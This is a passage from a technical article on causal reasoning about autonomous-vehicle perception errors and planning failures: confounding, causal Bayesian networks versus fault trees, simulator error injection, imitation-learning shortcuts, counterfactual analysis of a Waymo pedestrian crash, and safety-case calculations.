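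The synthetic fog worked less well for detectors. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on it and then fine-tuned them on real fog. At the usual learning rate, the networks retained the peculiarities of the synthetic images and did worse than networks trained on real fog alone. At a learning rate ten times higher, they did slightly better, by at most 0.0117 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Panwar and colleagues found a related problem with programs that remove fog from images. Two standard image-quality scores were poor predictors of whether the cleaned image would help the detector. So in a causal graph of the form fog → image quality → missed object, image quality is probably the wrong middle variable.

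Camera settings can also distort the image. In low light, a camera can lengthen its exposure, which blurs moving objects; widen its aperture, which puts near or distant objects out of focus; or amplify the signal, which adds noise. Drenkow and colleagues point out that all three distortions can occur together, and that correcting one setting often replaces one distortion with another. The usual robustness tests add blur or noise to clean images one at a time, so they provide little evidence of how well a perception component works at dusk.

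Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, offers a way to keep track of such mechanisms. An analyst lists the sources of perception problems in the vehicle, the environment and the target, links them to factors such as glare and motion blur, and then links those factors to the perception task. Glare, for instance, requires both a low sun and a camera facing it. The framework is meant to support safety-case statements such as "detection probability drops to 90% in heavy rain", but it includes no measurements. That example is also ambiguous, because the drop could include the effects of other conditions that accompany rain or be due to the rain alone.

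### Observed luminance and chosen brightness

Gansch and colleagues show with a small example how far apart the two readings can be. A camera-based detector sometimes misses objects. Its miss rate depends on the weather and on luminance, the light intensity of the object, and luminance in turn depends on the weather. Weather is therefore a confounder. All the probabilities are invented:

| Weather | Share of cases | Low / medium / high luminance | Miss rate at low / medium / high luminance |
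|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5 / 40 / 55% | 4.0 / 3.5 / 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20 / 60 / 20% | 7.5 / 7.0 / 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60 / 30 / 10% | 11.0 / 9.0 / 10.5% |

Averaging over luminance within each row gives miss rates of 3.80% in sun, 7.30% in rain and 10.35% in snow. The overall rate is

0.6 × 3.80% + 0.3 × 7.30% + 0.1 × 10.35% = 5.5%.

Now suppose an engineer selects the records with high luminance. They make up 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 40% of all cases. Of these, 82.5% come from sunny weather, 15% from rain and only 2.5% from snow, so

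P(miss | L = high) = 0.825 × 4.0% + 0.15 × 8.0% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.76%.

High luminance looks helpful. To find out what it does by itself, the engineer has to leave the weather as it was and set only the luminance:

P(miss | do(L = high)) = 0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 8.0% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%
P(miss | do(L = medium)) = 0.6 × 3.5% + 0.3 × 7.0% + 0.1 × 9.0% = 5.10%

The same calculation for low luminance gives 8.20% under observation and 5.75% under intervention. High luminance is therefore the best of the three levels in the recorded data but the worst under intervention.

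If an operator allowed the vehicle to drive only in high luminance, it would miss 4.76% of objects, because that rule would select mostly sunny days. But this figure is misleading for an engineer who wants to alter the images.

Gansch and colleagues follow two such engineers, who each add a step that adjusts the brightness of the image before it reaches the detector. The first trusts the correlation and brightens. The step raises half of the medium images to high and a tenth of the low ones to medium. On sunny days the shares of low, medium and high brightness change from 5, 40 and 55% to 4.5, 20.5 and 75%, and the miss rate becomes 3.90%. With the corresponding figures for rain and snow, the overall rate is

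0.6 × 3.90% + 0.3 × 7.59% + 0.1 × 10.46% = 5.66%,

which is worse than without the step. The second engineer uses the interventional figures and aims for medium brightness. This step treats dark images in the same way, leaves medium ones alone and darkens 40% of the bright ones. The result is

0.6 × 3.69% + 0.3 × 7.21% + 0.1 × 10.17% = 5.39%.

Both calculations use the same table of miss rates for luminance and for the adjusted brightness, which treats an image brightened by software as equivalent to an image of a brighter object. This is doubtful, since brightening a dark image also amplifies its noise, and darkening an overexposed one does not restore the detail in its white areas. The developer can avoid this assumption, without needing a causal graph, by applying each adjustment to recorded images, running the detector again and counting the misses. A graph is more useful for conditions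 that act before the camera, such as weather and occlusion, because the developer cannot change them and record the same scene again.

### From fault trees to causal networks

Safety engineers have long used another diagram, the fault tree, to trace failures to their causes. It starts with an undesired event at the top and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events, whose probabilities the engineer then combines. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, lists the independence of the basic events as one of the method's assumptions. This assumption is often reasonable for component faults such as a burnt-out resistor and a leaking seal, but less so for road conditions, which tend to occur together.

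Gansch and colleagues compare the two methods on a perception system with two sensors, each with its own detection algorithm. Sensor 1 has trouble with small objects and occluded (partly hidden) ones. Sensor 2 has trouble with dense traffic and distant objects. A fusion step combines their outputs and normally misses an object only if both sensors do.

In the fault tree, the four triggering conditions are independent and each is either present or absent. The causal Bayesian network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, because vehicles in dense traffic hide one another and small objects are easier to hide. Occlusion can now be large, partial or absent. The network also replaces the fault tree's gates with probabilities. The fusion step misses an object in 95% of cases when both sensors miss it, and in 0.01% of cases when only one does. Gansch and colleagues justify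 using probabilities by arguing that a model of objects rather than pixels cannot predict every output exactly.

With the paper's numbers, sensor 1 misses 1.5% of objects, sensor 2 misses 1.2%, and the combined system misses 1.86 in 10,000. Treating the two sensors as independent would give 1.76 in 10,000. The shared influence of traffic raises the combined miss rate by only about 6%, but a shared cause that the graph omits could have a much larger effect.

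The diagrams differ more in how they rank the conditions by importance. Fault tree analysts often use Birnbaum importance, the rate at which the probability of the top event changes with the probability of a basic event. By this measure, occlusion ranks third of the four conditions in the fault tree and first in the network. Gansch and colleagues attribute the difference to traffic density, which makes occlusion more likely and also impairs sensor 2. The network's higher figure for occlusion therefore partly reflects the effect of traffic density on sensor 2.

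A second fault tree metric, risk reduction worth (RRW), is the probability of the top event divided by its probability when a given condition is absent. For dense traffic, the fault tree gives an RRW of infinity, which would mean the system never misses anything in lighter traffic. The network gives a more believable 3.59.

An engineer can also build a network by converting a fault tree. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) turns the tree's causal links into arrows between variables such as data appropriateness, model robustness and test coverage. This saves work, but conditions that were independent in the tree stay independent in the network until someone adds arrows between them.

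### Ranking the conditions by their effects

Gansch and colleagues use two ratios to rank environmental conditions by their causal effect on perception errors. Both ratios require a reference state for each condition, such as no occlusion.

Relative causal effect (RCE) = P(miss | do(X = x)) / P(miss | do(X = reference))
Interventional risk reduction worth (IRRW) = P(miss) / P(miss | do(X = reference))

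The RCE does not depend on how often the condition occurs. If a condition multiplies misses by ten but occurs in one of a thousand cases, its RCE is 10 while its IRRW is about 1.01. A high RCE is a reason to look for a systematic weakness, and a high IRRW indicates that fixing it would noticeably improve average performance.

| Condition and reference | RCE | RRW | IRRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic, compared with light | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
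| Distant object, compared with close | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Large occlusion, compared with none | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Small object, compared with normal | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Nothing in the graph influences traffic, distance or size, so observing one of these conditions gives the same result as setting it. This does not hold for occlusion, because records without occlusion come disproportionately from light traffic, where sensor 2 also works better. The RRW of 2.49 for occlusion includes that advantage. Removing occlusion while leaving traffic unchanged would reduce misses by a factor of only 1.97. Developers cannot remove traffic, but they could make both sensors work as well in dense traffic as in light traffic, which would reduce misses by a factor of at most 4.64.

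Fault tree analysts also look for cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that together cause the top event. The corresponding calculation in a causal network sets two conditions at once. Dense traffic with large occlusion produces 7.6 misses per 10,000 objects, 32 times the 0.24 produced by light traffic with no occlusion. This is the largest ratio of any pair because the two conditions together weaken both sensors. The ratio for a small object with large occlusion is only 9.7, because both conditions affect sensor 1, and sensor 2 usually still detects the object.

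Gansch and colleagues conclude that the fusion step is the critical component and that pairs of conditions acting on one sensor rank low. A distant object in dense traffic is an exception in their results, with a value of 23, although these two conditions act mainly on sensor 2. The value is high because this sensor misses 20 times as many distant objects in dense traffic as close ones in light traffic, and redundancy cannot make up for so large a loss.

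Traffic density affects the fused output through two paths, one through occlusion and sensor 1 and the other through sensor 2. To separate them, the analyst sets the traffic to dense for one path and to light for the other. Dense traffic multiplies the misses by 1.19 through occlusion alone and by 8.13 through sensor 2 alone. An engineer who wants to reduce the effect of traffic should therefore work on sensor 2. The path through sensor 2 accounts for 82% of the increase in misses and the path through occlusion for 2%. The remaining 16% occurs only when both sensors get worse together.

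These path-specific effects are counterfactual because no vehicle can drive in dense and light traffic at once. A causal Bayesian network does not always determine counterfactual quantities, but it does here because the graph has no hidden common causes and the two paths start with different arrows from traffic density.

Gansch and colleagues state that their data do not come from an actual system, so the ratio of 32 is not evidence about any vehicle. They do consider the example close to a possible application. Some entries are odd, such as sensor 2 missing close objects more often than distant ones in light traffic. Gansch and colleagues name validation with real data as the next task, with simulated data as a possible intermediate step.

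Every RCE above is a ratio of two interventional probabilities, and the contrast between 4.76% and 5.85% shows what a purely correlational analysis gets wrong. Burton and colleagues' 2026 criticism that the model is mainly correlational and doesn't support interventions is therefore wrong as a description of the calculations. The criticism is stronger if it concerns evidence, because nobody has carried out any of these interventions on a real detector. Gansch and colleagues propose that experts draw the arrows and that the probabilities are then estimated from data. If those data come from ordinary driving, the results are causal only as long as the graph contains every important common cause.

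### Finding conditions that the experts missed

Adee and co-authors, including Gansch, had already combined expert knowledge with real data in this way for a lidar system. The data came from four lidars on the roof corners of a car, driven mostly on European motorways, and a trained network detected the vehicles. Two experts drew a causal graph with seven variables. In the graph, weather influences the state of the road and the illumination of the scene, both of these influence reflections, and reflections influence whether the network misses a vehicle. Occlusion and truncation, where the edge of the view cuts off part of the vehicle, also directly influence whether it is missed. Adee estimated the graph's probabilities by counting cases in 80% of the data and kept the rest for testing.

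The test searches for scenes that the graph explains badly. For each object in the test data, the program looks up the probability of its outcome in the learned table, such as the probability of a miss for a fully visible vehicle without reflections. It then calculates a p-value, the share of training cases whose outcomes were at least as improbable. An object counts as surprising if its p-value is below 5%. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene are surprising, the program flags the scene and the experts look at it.

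In the run that flagged the most scenes for missed vehicles, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 scenes and none in the other 29. They cited dense traffic and unusual vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. Five scenes contained cars loaded on a trailer. Eight times the experts blamed an error in the human labels, so those cases may not have been perception errors.

Adee then added several candidates to the graph, relearned the probabilities and repeated the test. If dense traffic causes misses, a table with separate miss rates for each traffic density makes those misses less surprising, and the program flags fewer scenes.

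| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density → missed vehicle | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or city → missed vehicle | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) → missed vehicle | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

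Distinguishing motorways from cities slightly reduced the number of flagged scenes, but the experts asked for more data before drawing an arrow because the data contained 199,645 motorway points and only 863 from cities. The two arrows they accepted make traffic density a confounder of occlusion and missed vehicles. It has the same role in the two-sensor example, so some real data supports that part of the invented model.

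A better fit does not show that the added variable causes the misses, because any variable correlated with the true cause can make them less surprising. Adee concedes that a missing third variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic. The test also works best when the unusual scenes are only in the test data. A random split puts them in both the training and test data, which makes them look less unusual. The method seems useful for directing two experts to the few per cent of scenes worth their time, but, as Adee acknowledges, it cannot show that the resulting list of conditions is complete.

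### Measurements on real detectors

Recent studies of detectors report many differences between weather conditions but few causal effects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detection in clear weather, fog, rain and at night. The results were least stable at night, and the detector found fewer vehicles in rain than in fog. The study attributes the decline to poorer visibility and changed illumination. This is plausible, but images from different conditions can also differ in streets and traffic, as sunny and snowy images do in the luminance example. Mohamed and Huang mention that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are usually out in fog. If dense traffic causes misses, this alone would make a detector look better in fog than it is.

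For some decisions, the plain difference in miss rates between weather conditions is enough. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves a camera detector unchanged and adjusts only its threshold, the confidence above which it reports an object, with the aim of missing no more than 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector exceeded this limit in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept it within the limit but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. A vehicle that observes fog and selects the threshold for fog needs only the miss rate given fog, not its causes. Any causal graph should still include the threshold, because a miss rate is hard to interpret without it, and false alarms as a second outcome.

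*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses disagreement among several models as a warning sign and finds that disagreement increases markedly under certain conditions. It describes the result in one case, moderate occlusion at 30 mph, as potentially unsafe. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labeled images, but it can't reveal an object that all the models miss.

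*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses an image generator to search for pictures on which a detector fails. In low-contrast images with fog or rain, the network's attention tended to shift away from the car, most often to the road, and the network then missed the car. The failures also tended to show autumn foliage, while images without errors often had bright green leaves. Brown leaves may cause the misses, or they may merely be correlated with low contrast. Because the network is fixed, a tester could check this by recolouring the leaves in one failed image and running the detector again. If it then finds the car, the leaves made the difference in that image, provided the edit changed nothing else. This would be a counterfactual result about a single case.

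Drenkow and colleagues tested whether causal effects can be recovered without such editing. They generated ten random causal graphs, each with five kinds of image distortion that could influence one another, and applied the distortions to 50,000 ordinary photographs. For three networks, they used an adjustment set to estimate each distortion's effect on accuracy from the resulting records. Because they controlled the distortions, they could also measure each true effect by intervening. The estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, while a typical distortion lowered accuracy by about five points.

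An error of that size would still be too large for the luminance example, where the observed and interventional miss rates differ by 1.1 points and the better design gains only 0.1. The true effect of a distortion also depended on which other distortions occurred with it. One distortion lowered the same network's accuracy by 8.2 points when it occurred alone, but by 5.3 and 2.4 points in two of the graphs. A developer who measures the effect of blur in one ODD therefore can't assume the same effect in another.

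They then repeated the estimates with deliberately wrong graphs. Adding up to four superfluous arrows raised the average error by at most 0.04 points, while leaving out up to four arrows raised it by about 0.4 points, and considerably more in some cases. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow should therefore probably draw it. However, the records still contained every distortion, so the experiment did not test the effect of unmeasured causes.

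Drenkow and colleagues simulated the distortions because public image collections rarely include the camera's exposure time, aperture and sensitivity. An adjustment set may need to include these settings, and a developer's own fleet can record them with every image.

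## How perception errors and planning decisions lead to collisions

Most missed objects do not lead to a collision. The missed car may be far from the planned path, or its driver may brake. To estimate collision risk from a miss rate, an analyst also needs to know how a miss changes the planner's action and how that action affects the chance of a collision. Driving logs are poor evidence for either effect because of confounding. Dense traffic, for example, makes both misses and collisions more likely.

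### Injecting errors at random

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) avoids confounding from traffic and weather by creating perception errors in a driving simulator. It uses "hallucination" for any false output of the perception system. A program alters the list of vehicles passed from perception to the controller at random times. This randomization removes the arrows in the causal graph from traffic and weather to the perception error, which collecting more driving logs cannot do.

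The simulated car starts 250 m from a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach on the cross street at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the junction will be free, picks the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit, and uses throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap.

The six types of error have 20 variants in total. Nascimento and colleagues tested each variant at five probabilities from 1% to 50%, in both a permanent and an intermittent form. For a permanent error, the program randomly determined at the start of the run whether the error occurred, and any error lasted until the end. For an intermittent one, it repeated the draw in every control cycle, about 70 times a second. This gave 200 conditions with about 50 runs each, plus a baseline condition with about 9,000 runs. After they discarded failed runs, 18,356 remained.

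| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing vehicle missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| No detections in a sector 40–60° wide | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Positions rotated by 5–25° | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Distances to the junction wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

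Across all types, injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. The published statistics imply collision rates of about 1.3% without injection and 3.9% with it.

These averages understate the effect of an error that occurs. The five probabilities average 18%, so about four in five of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. Even so, the odds of a collision in the permanent runs were 3.86 times the baseline. If the error-free runs had the baseline collision rate, about one in five of the runs with a permanent error ended in a collision. An analyst needs this rate for P(collision | do(error)).

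The effect also depends heavily on which vehicle is involved. Missing the first crossing vehicle, or falsely detecting one in its place, multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09, while the same errors with the third vehicle reduced the odds to 0.24 times the baseline. Rotating all positions 25° to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 s made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 s tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute most of these patterns to the layout of the junction and the timing of its traffic. A causal graph with a single arrow from "missed vehicle" to "collision" would therefore be too coarse, and would need at least a variable for the missed vehicle's position relative to the planned path.

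Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to the nearest crossing vehicle. The average distance fell from 8.62 m to 7.02 m, which they interpret as a loss of safety margin caused by the errors. But the errors cannot be the main cause, because the reduction was nearly the same when they had a probability of 1% (1.62 m) as when they had a probability of 50% (1.77 m). For permanent errors, the reduction averaged 1.73 m over all runs. If only the 18% of runs with an error contributed to that average, those runs would have had to come closer by about 9.5 m on average, more than the baseline distance of 8.62 m. Something else must differ between the baseline runs and the others, perhaps the timing of the software.

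The collision results are more convincing because they also hold when the injection runs, which share the same set-up, are compared with each other. The odds of a collision relative to the baseline rise from 0.64 at an injection probability of 1% to 8.53 at 50%, a thirteenfold increase. Nascimento and colleagues ask future studies to report how many errors became active, which would remove much of the doubt.

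A developer can combine such results with the error rates of a real detector:

P(collision) = Σ P(scene) · P(error | scene) · P(collision | do(error), scene).

The sum runs over all scenes and errors, including "no error". The scene description has to include every confounder of errors and collisions. Injecting errors at random gives the last factor, but only for the scenes and controller tested, which here are one junction and a simple controller. A planner that keeps tracking a vehicle for a second after it disappears from the list would handle intermittent misses much better, so the developer has to repeat the experiment with the planner that will go into the vehicle.

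### Braking for the wrong reason

A planner can also fail when perception is perfect. Developers often train planners by imitation, adjusting a network until it reproduces what human drivers did in recorded scenes. The network learns to rely on whatever best predicts the driver's action, which may not be what caused it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera inside the car records the road and a light on the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the braking turns on the light. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on. If each braking manoeuvre in the recordings lasts three seconds and the network makes ten decisions a second, this rule correctly predicts 29 of the 30 braking decisions and fails only on the first, before the light has come on. On the road, failing on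 the first decision means the car never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

A planner can get worse when it receives more information, as shown by the improvement in driving when the dashboard's brake light is covered. De Haan and colleagues trained networks that each relied on a different subset of the inputs, then chose among them by letting them act or by asking an expert. Both methods add an intervention that the recordings lack.

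A tester can look for the same fault by deleting something that should not matter. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people mark which road users in recorded scenes influenced the recording vehicle's driving. They then deleted the others and ran motion-forecasting networks on the edited scenes. A network that relied only on causes would have made nearly the same forecasts as before, but the forecasting error of every network tested changed by 25 to 38%. Some of that change may come from the deletion itself, since a street with half its parked cars missing looks unlike the training data. Forecasting is also a different task from planning, although a planner usually relies on forecasts.

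These results predate current planners, but the cause of the problem remains. According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, developers now widely use imitation, reinforcement learning and learned world models in simulation, and increasingly in vehicles on the road. Reinforcement learning, in which the planner acts and receives a score, reduces the risk, but only for shortcuts that fail in the simulator. For example, a planner that waits for the brake light will crash during training. A low imitation error on recorded drives doesn't show whether the planner relies on a shortcut, as the 29 correct decisions out of 30 illustrate. For a safety case, the developer would do better to run the deletion test on the planner itself and repeat it after each retraining.

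Some recent planners also generate text explaining their decisions. Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA presented in 2025, generates a short explanation before it outputs a trajectory, for instance that the vehicle is slowing for a pedestrian who is about to cross. NVIDIA trained it on explanations that link driving decisions to causes in the scene, and used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the explanation and the trajectory.

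Agreement between a planner's explanation and its trajectory is weak evidence that the stated reason is the real one. The scene influences both, so they can match even if neither affects the other. A planner that brakes because of the dashboard light could still produce a sentence about the pedestrian, who is usually there when the light is on. To test whether the text affects the trajectory, a tester can replace "pedestrian crossing" with "road clear" and keep the images the same. Even if the trajectory changes, the text may depend on the wrong part of the image. The tester therefore also has to remove only the pedestrian from the images and check that both the explanation and the braking disappear, then remove only the light and check that both remain. Without such tests, the stated reason is a hypothesis about the planner, useful for choosing what to remove first.

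### How other drivers would have reacted

Once the planner has chosen an action, the outcome depends on how other road users respond. A recorded drive contains only one action and what followed it. Suppose the recorded driver merged behind a van and a tester wants to know whether merging ahead of it would have been safe. If the simulator replays the log, the van keeps its recorded speed whatever the tested car does. The van may hit the tested car where a real driver would have let it in. It will also never speed up to close the gap, as some real drivers do.

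Driving logs can understate the collision risk of a planner that merges ahead of every van, and collecting more logs may not fix this. Drivers tend to merge ahead of a van when its driver is leaving room, so the recorded merges mostly involve cooperative van drivers. The planner will also merge ahead of uncooperative ones. The van driver's willingness to give way is a confounder because it affects both whether another driver merges and whether the merge leads to a collision.

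Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators, including SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA, typically either replay recorded trajectories or move the other vehicles by simple rules. A standard car-following rule sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Such rules reproduce overall traffic patterns reasonably well, but not the variety of individual drivers. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys neglected. This requires simulated drivers to still behave realistically when the tested car does something absent from the data.

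In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) provide several futures for the same situation. An expert program with full access to the simulator's data first drives a route in CARLA, and they mark the moment just before it makes a safety-relevant manoeuvre. They then rerun the route twelve times with the same settings, once for each of three strengths of accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right. The car performs the chosen action for 2.5 seconds from the marked moment, and then the expert takes over again. From 24,116 attempted drives, they kept 606 situations with 13 futures each.

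With these data they trained a network to predict the outcome of a manoeuvre from the preceding few seconds. On 87 held-out situations, its predicted path was off by 2.2 m on average, compared with 4.9 m for a network given only the manoeuvre and 4.2 m for one given only the history. Choosing manoeuvres by the network's predictions also came closer to the best of the 13 than always following the typical ranking from the training data. However, the predictions did not yield a usable safety rule. A guard meant to allow only manoeuvres that keep enough distance from other road users, with a margin for prediction errors, rejected every alternative to the expert's own driving.

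Khanzada and colleagues call the 13 futures "matched intervention rollouts" and claim neither exact causal effects nor safer driving. The simulator cannot resume from a saved state in their set-up, so each drive restarts from the beginning of the route, and the traffic at the marked moment may differ slightly. Their manoeuvres also change several things at once. For example, "accelerate" also sets the steering straight, so if the car fails to follow a bend, the throttle may not be the cause.

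CARLA controls the other cars in *BranchDrive*, so the recorded reactions are a program's, not people's. The 606 situations are those that replayed almost identically, which may favour scenes where small differences have little effect, and they cover only nine of the original 38 scenario types. The data are a good test of whether a network can compare manoeuvres within one simulator, but they do not show how the van driver, who was never asked to give way, would have responded.

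### What would have happened in a particular crash

Investigators can analyze a crash between several drivers in the same way as the earlier case of the cyclist. They infer the unknown quantities from the record, change one driver's action and recompute the outcome, but they must now include how the other drivers would have responded.

Howard demonstrates this with SimCARS, a set of connected SCMs for vehicles and their drivers. The German motorway recordings contain no crashes, so Howard created one by altering a recorded scene. Car B starts to brake, car A moves into B's lane just afterwards, and the two collide. Simulating the scene without the lane change gives no collision, but simulating it without B's braking makes B hit another vehicle instead. Howard applies the legal "but-for" test, under which an action is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and concludes that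 A is to blame.

That conclusion depends on how one defines the harm. Without braking, B would have hit something else, so its braking made no difference if the harm is any collision, but was also necessary if the harm is a collision between A and B. Most people would still blame A because drivers ought to brake for an obstacle, but the equations do not contain that norm. Howard also notes that the result is unsurprising, since the experiment gave A an unnatural manoeuvre.

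The unknown quantities are harder to infer here than in the braking example because they include what each driver wanted. SimCARS assumes that a driver considers a range of speeds and lanes, predicts the result of each, and chooses the option with the highest reward. The later version estimates from the recording how much weight the driver gave to different goals at that moment. Two analysts using different reward functions could therefore reach different conclusions about the same crash.

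Companies already use this kind of counterfactual reasoning in public. In one study, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced the human drivers one at a time with its software. Later, in January 2026, it did the reverse and replaced its software with a model of a human driver.

On the morning of 23 January, a Waymo robotaxi without a passenger hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to preliminary facts in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the robotaxi's lane. She had minor injuries.

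Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's "peer-reviewed model" predicts a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model or give its inputs.

The three steps allow a rough check. Let v₀ be the speed of approach, v₁ the speed at contact, t the time between the girl's appearance and the start of braking, and a the deceleration, which this calculation takes as constant. The record then gives the distance that was available when she appeared:

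d = v₀t + (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a.

Now replace t with a human's longer reaction time t_h and keep everything else. The impact speed v_h follows from

v_h² = v₁² + 2a · v₀ · (t_h − t).

With hard braking on a dry road, about 8 m/s², an impact at 14 mph corresponds to a human who starts braking 0.26 s later than the software did. That assumption is not harsh on human drivers, since one who started more than about 0.4 s later than the software would have hit her at the full 17 mph. But a delay 0.1 s shorter gives an impact at 11.6 mph, and one 0.1 s longer gives 16.0 mph, so a single figure does not show how widely the impact speed would vary among attentive drivers.

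Waymo has published one such model of an attentive human, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's reaction time comes from data on drivers who had their eyes on the road. The reaction time grows with the time over which the surprising event unfolds, so an analyst has to decide when the event began. Shifting the curve that relates these two times up or down is similar to choosing a slower or faster percentile of drivers.

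Real drivers vary more than such models, and a reference driver who is always attentive sets a demanding standard compared with drivers as a whole. The model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reproduces many features of human emergency reactions, but its reaction times vary less than people's do. In one of the paper's scenarios, about a tenth of the human participants crashed without any visible reaction, possibly because they were distracted.

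Critics object to a different assumption, that the human arrives at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks Waymo's argument is similar to NIEON. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that such a model starts when the child becomes visible and leaves out any caution before that. A careful driver who sees children and stopped cars outside a school slows down before anyone runs out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that such a driver might have taken another route.

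In a causal graph, the driver influences the impact speed through two paths, one through the reaction time and one through the speed of approach. Waymo's figure is the effect through the first path alone, with the second held fixed. The same equation shows how much the second path could matter. A car with the software's reaction time and braking would have stopped before reaching the girl if its speed of approach had been at most

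√(v₀² − v₁²) = √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph,

whatever the values of t and a. A reduction of about 1 mph would have been enough. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but according to the NTSB, a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before it. The calculation is crude, because both speeds are rounded and real braking builds up gradually. It also assumes that the girl would have appeared when the car was equally far away. Still, a claim about reaction times cannot settle whether a careful human would have hit her at all.

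The comparison with an attentive human driver also makes an assumption about how the girl moved. She came from the car's left and the front right corner hit her, so she had almost cleared its path. A car that braked 0.26 s later would have reached her about 0.2 s sooner, when she was perhaps half a metre further left and still in front of it. This supports Waymo's premise that an attentive human driver would have hit her. But a car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

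The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is examining the second path. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's summary describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes it as queuing at a stop sign. The difference matters for the counterfactual because a double-parked car outside a school is a stronger sign that a child may get out than a car waiting in a queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. That would help establish when an attentive driver could first have expected her. Measuring how fast people drive past that school at half past eight would supply the other missing input, the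 human driver's approach speed.

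## From a causal estimate to a safety claim

A safety claim sets a limit on harm, and the safety case has to show that the harm stays below that limit, given the causal estimates, the data behind them and the assumptions that connect them. A developer may therefore know how much rain raises the rate of missed pedestrians and how often a miss ends in a collision without yet having a safety claim.

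### One claim and what supports it

A developer might claim that missed pedestrians in rain cause fewer than one injury in 100 million hours of automated driving. A "miss" here is a detection that comes too late for normal braking. The table lists what the developer would have to show, with invented numbers.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What rests on the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path in rain at most once in 6,000 hours, 90% of the time in light rain and 10% in heavy rain | Fleet records and weather data | Nothing, if the records come from the same ODD and a similar driving style |
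| The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians in light rain and 1 in 1,000 in heavy rain | Recorded drives, and track tests with dummies | The choice of variables to adjust for, such as daylight and traffic, where the tests differ from the road |
| A miss leads to a collision in at most 20% of cases in light rain and 80% in heavy rain | Errors injected in a simulator | The assumption that misses and collisions have no common causes besides those in the model |
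| Every collision injures the pedestrian | None, because this is the worst case | Nothing |

The case also needs assumptions that apply to every row, for instance that the vehicle on the road runs the tested software and never drives in heavier rain than the tests covered.

It is tempting to multiply the averages. The average miss rate is 1.9 in 10,000 and the average chance of a collision after a miss is 26%, so about 4.9 encounters in 100,000 end in a collision. At one encounter per 6,000 hours, that makes 0.8 injuries per 100 million hours, and the claim appears to hold. But both rates are high in heavy rain, and the averages hide this. Calculating light and heavy rain separately gives

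0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 9.8 in 100,000,

or 1.6 injuries per 100 million hours, and the claim fails.

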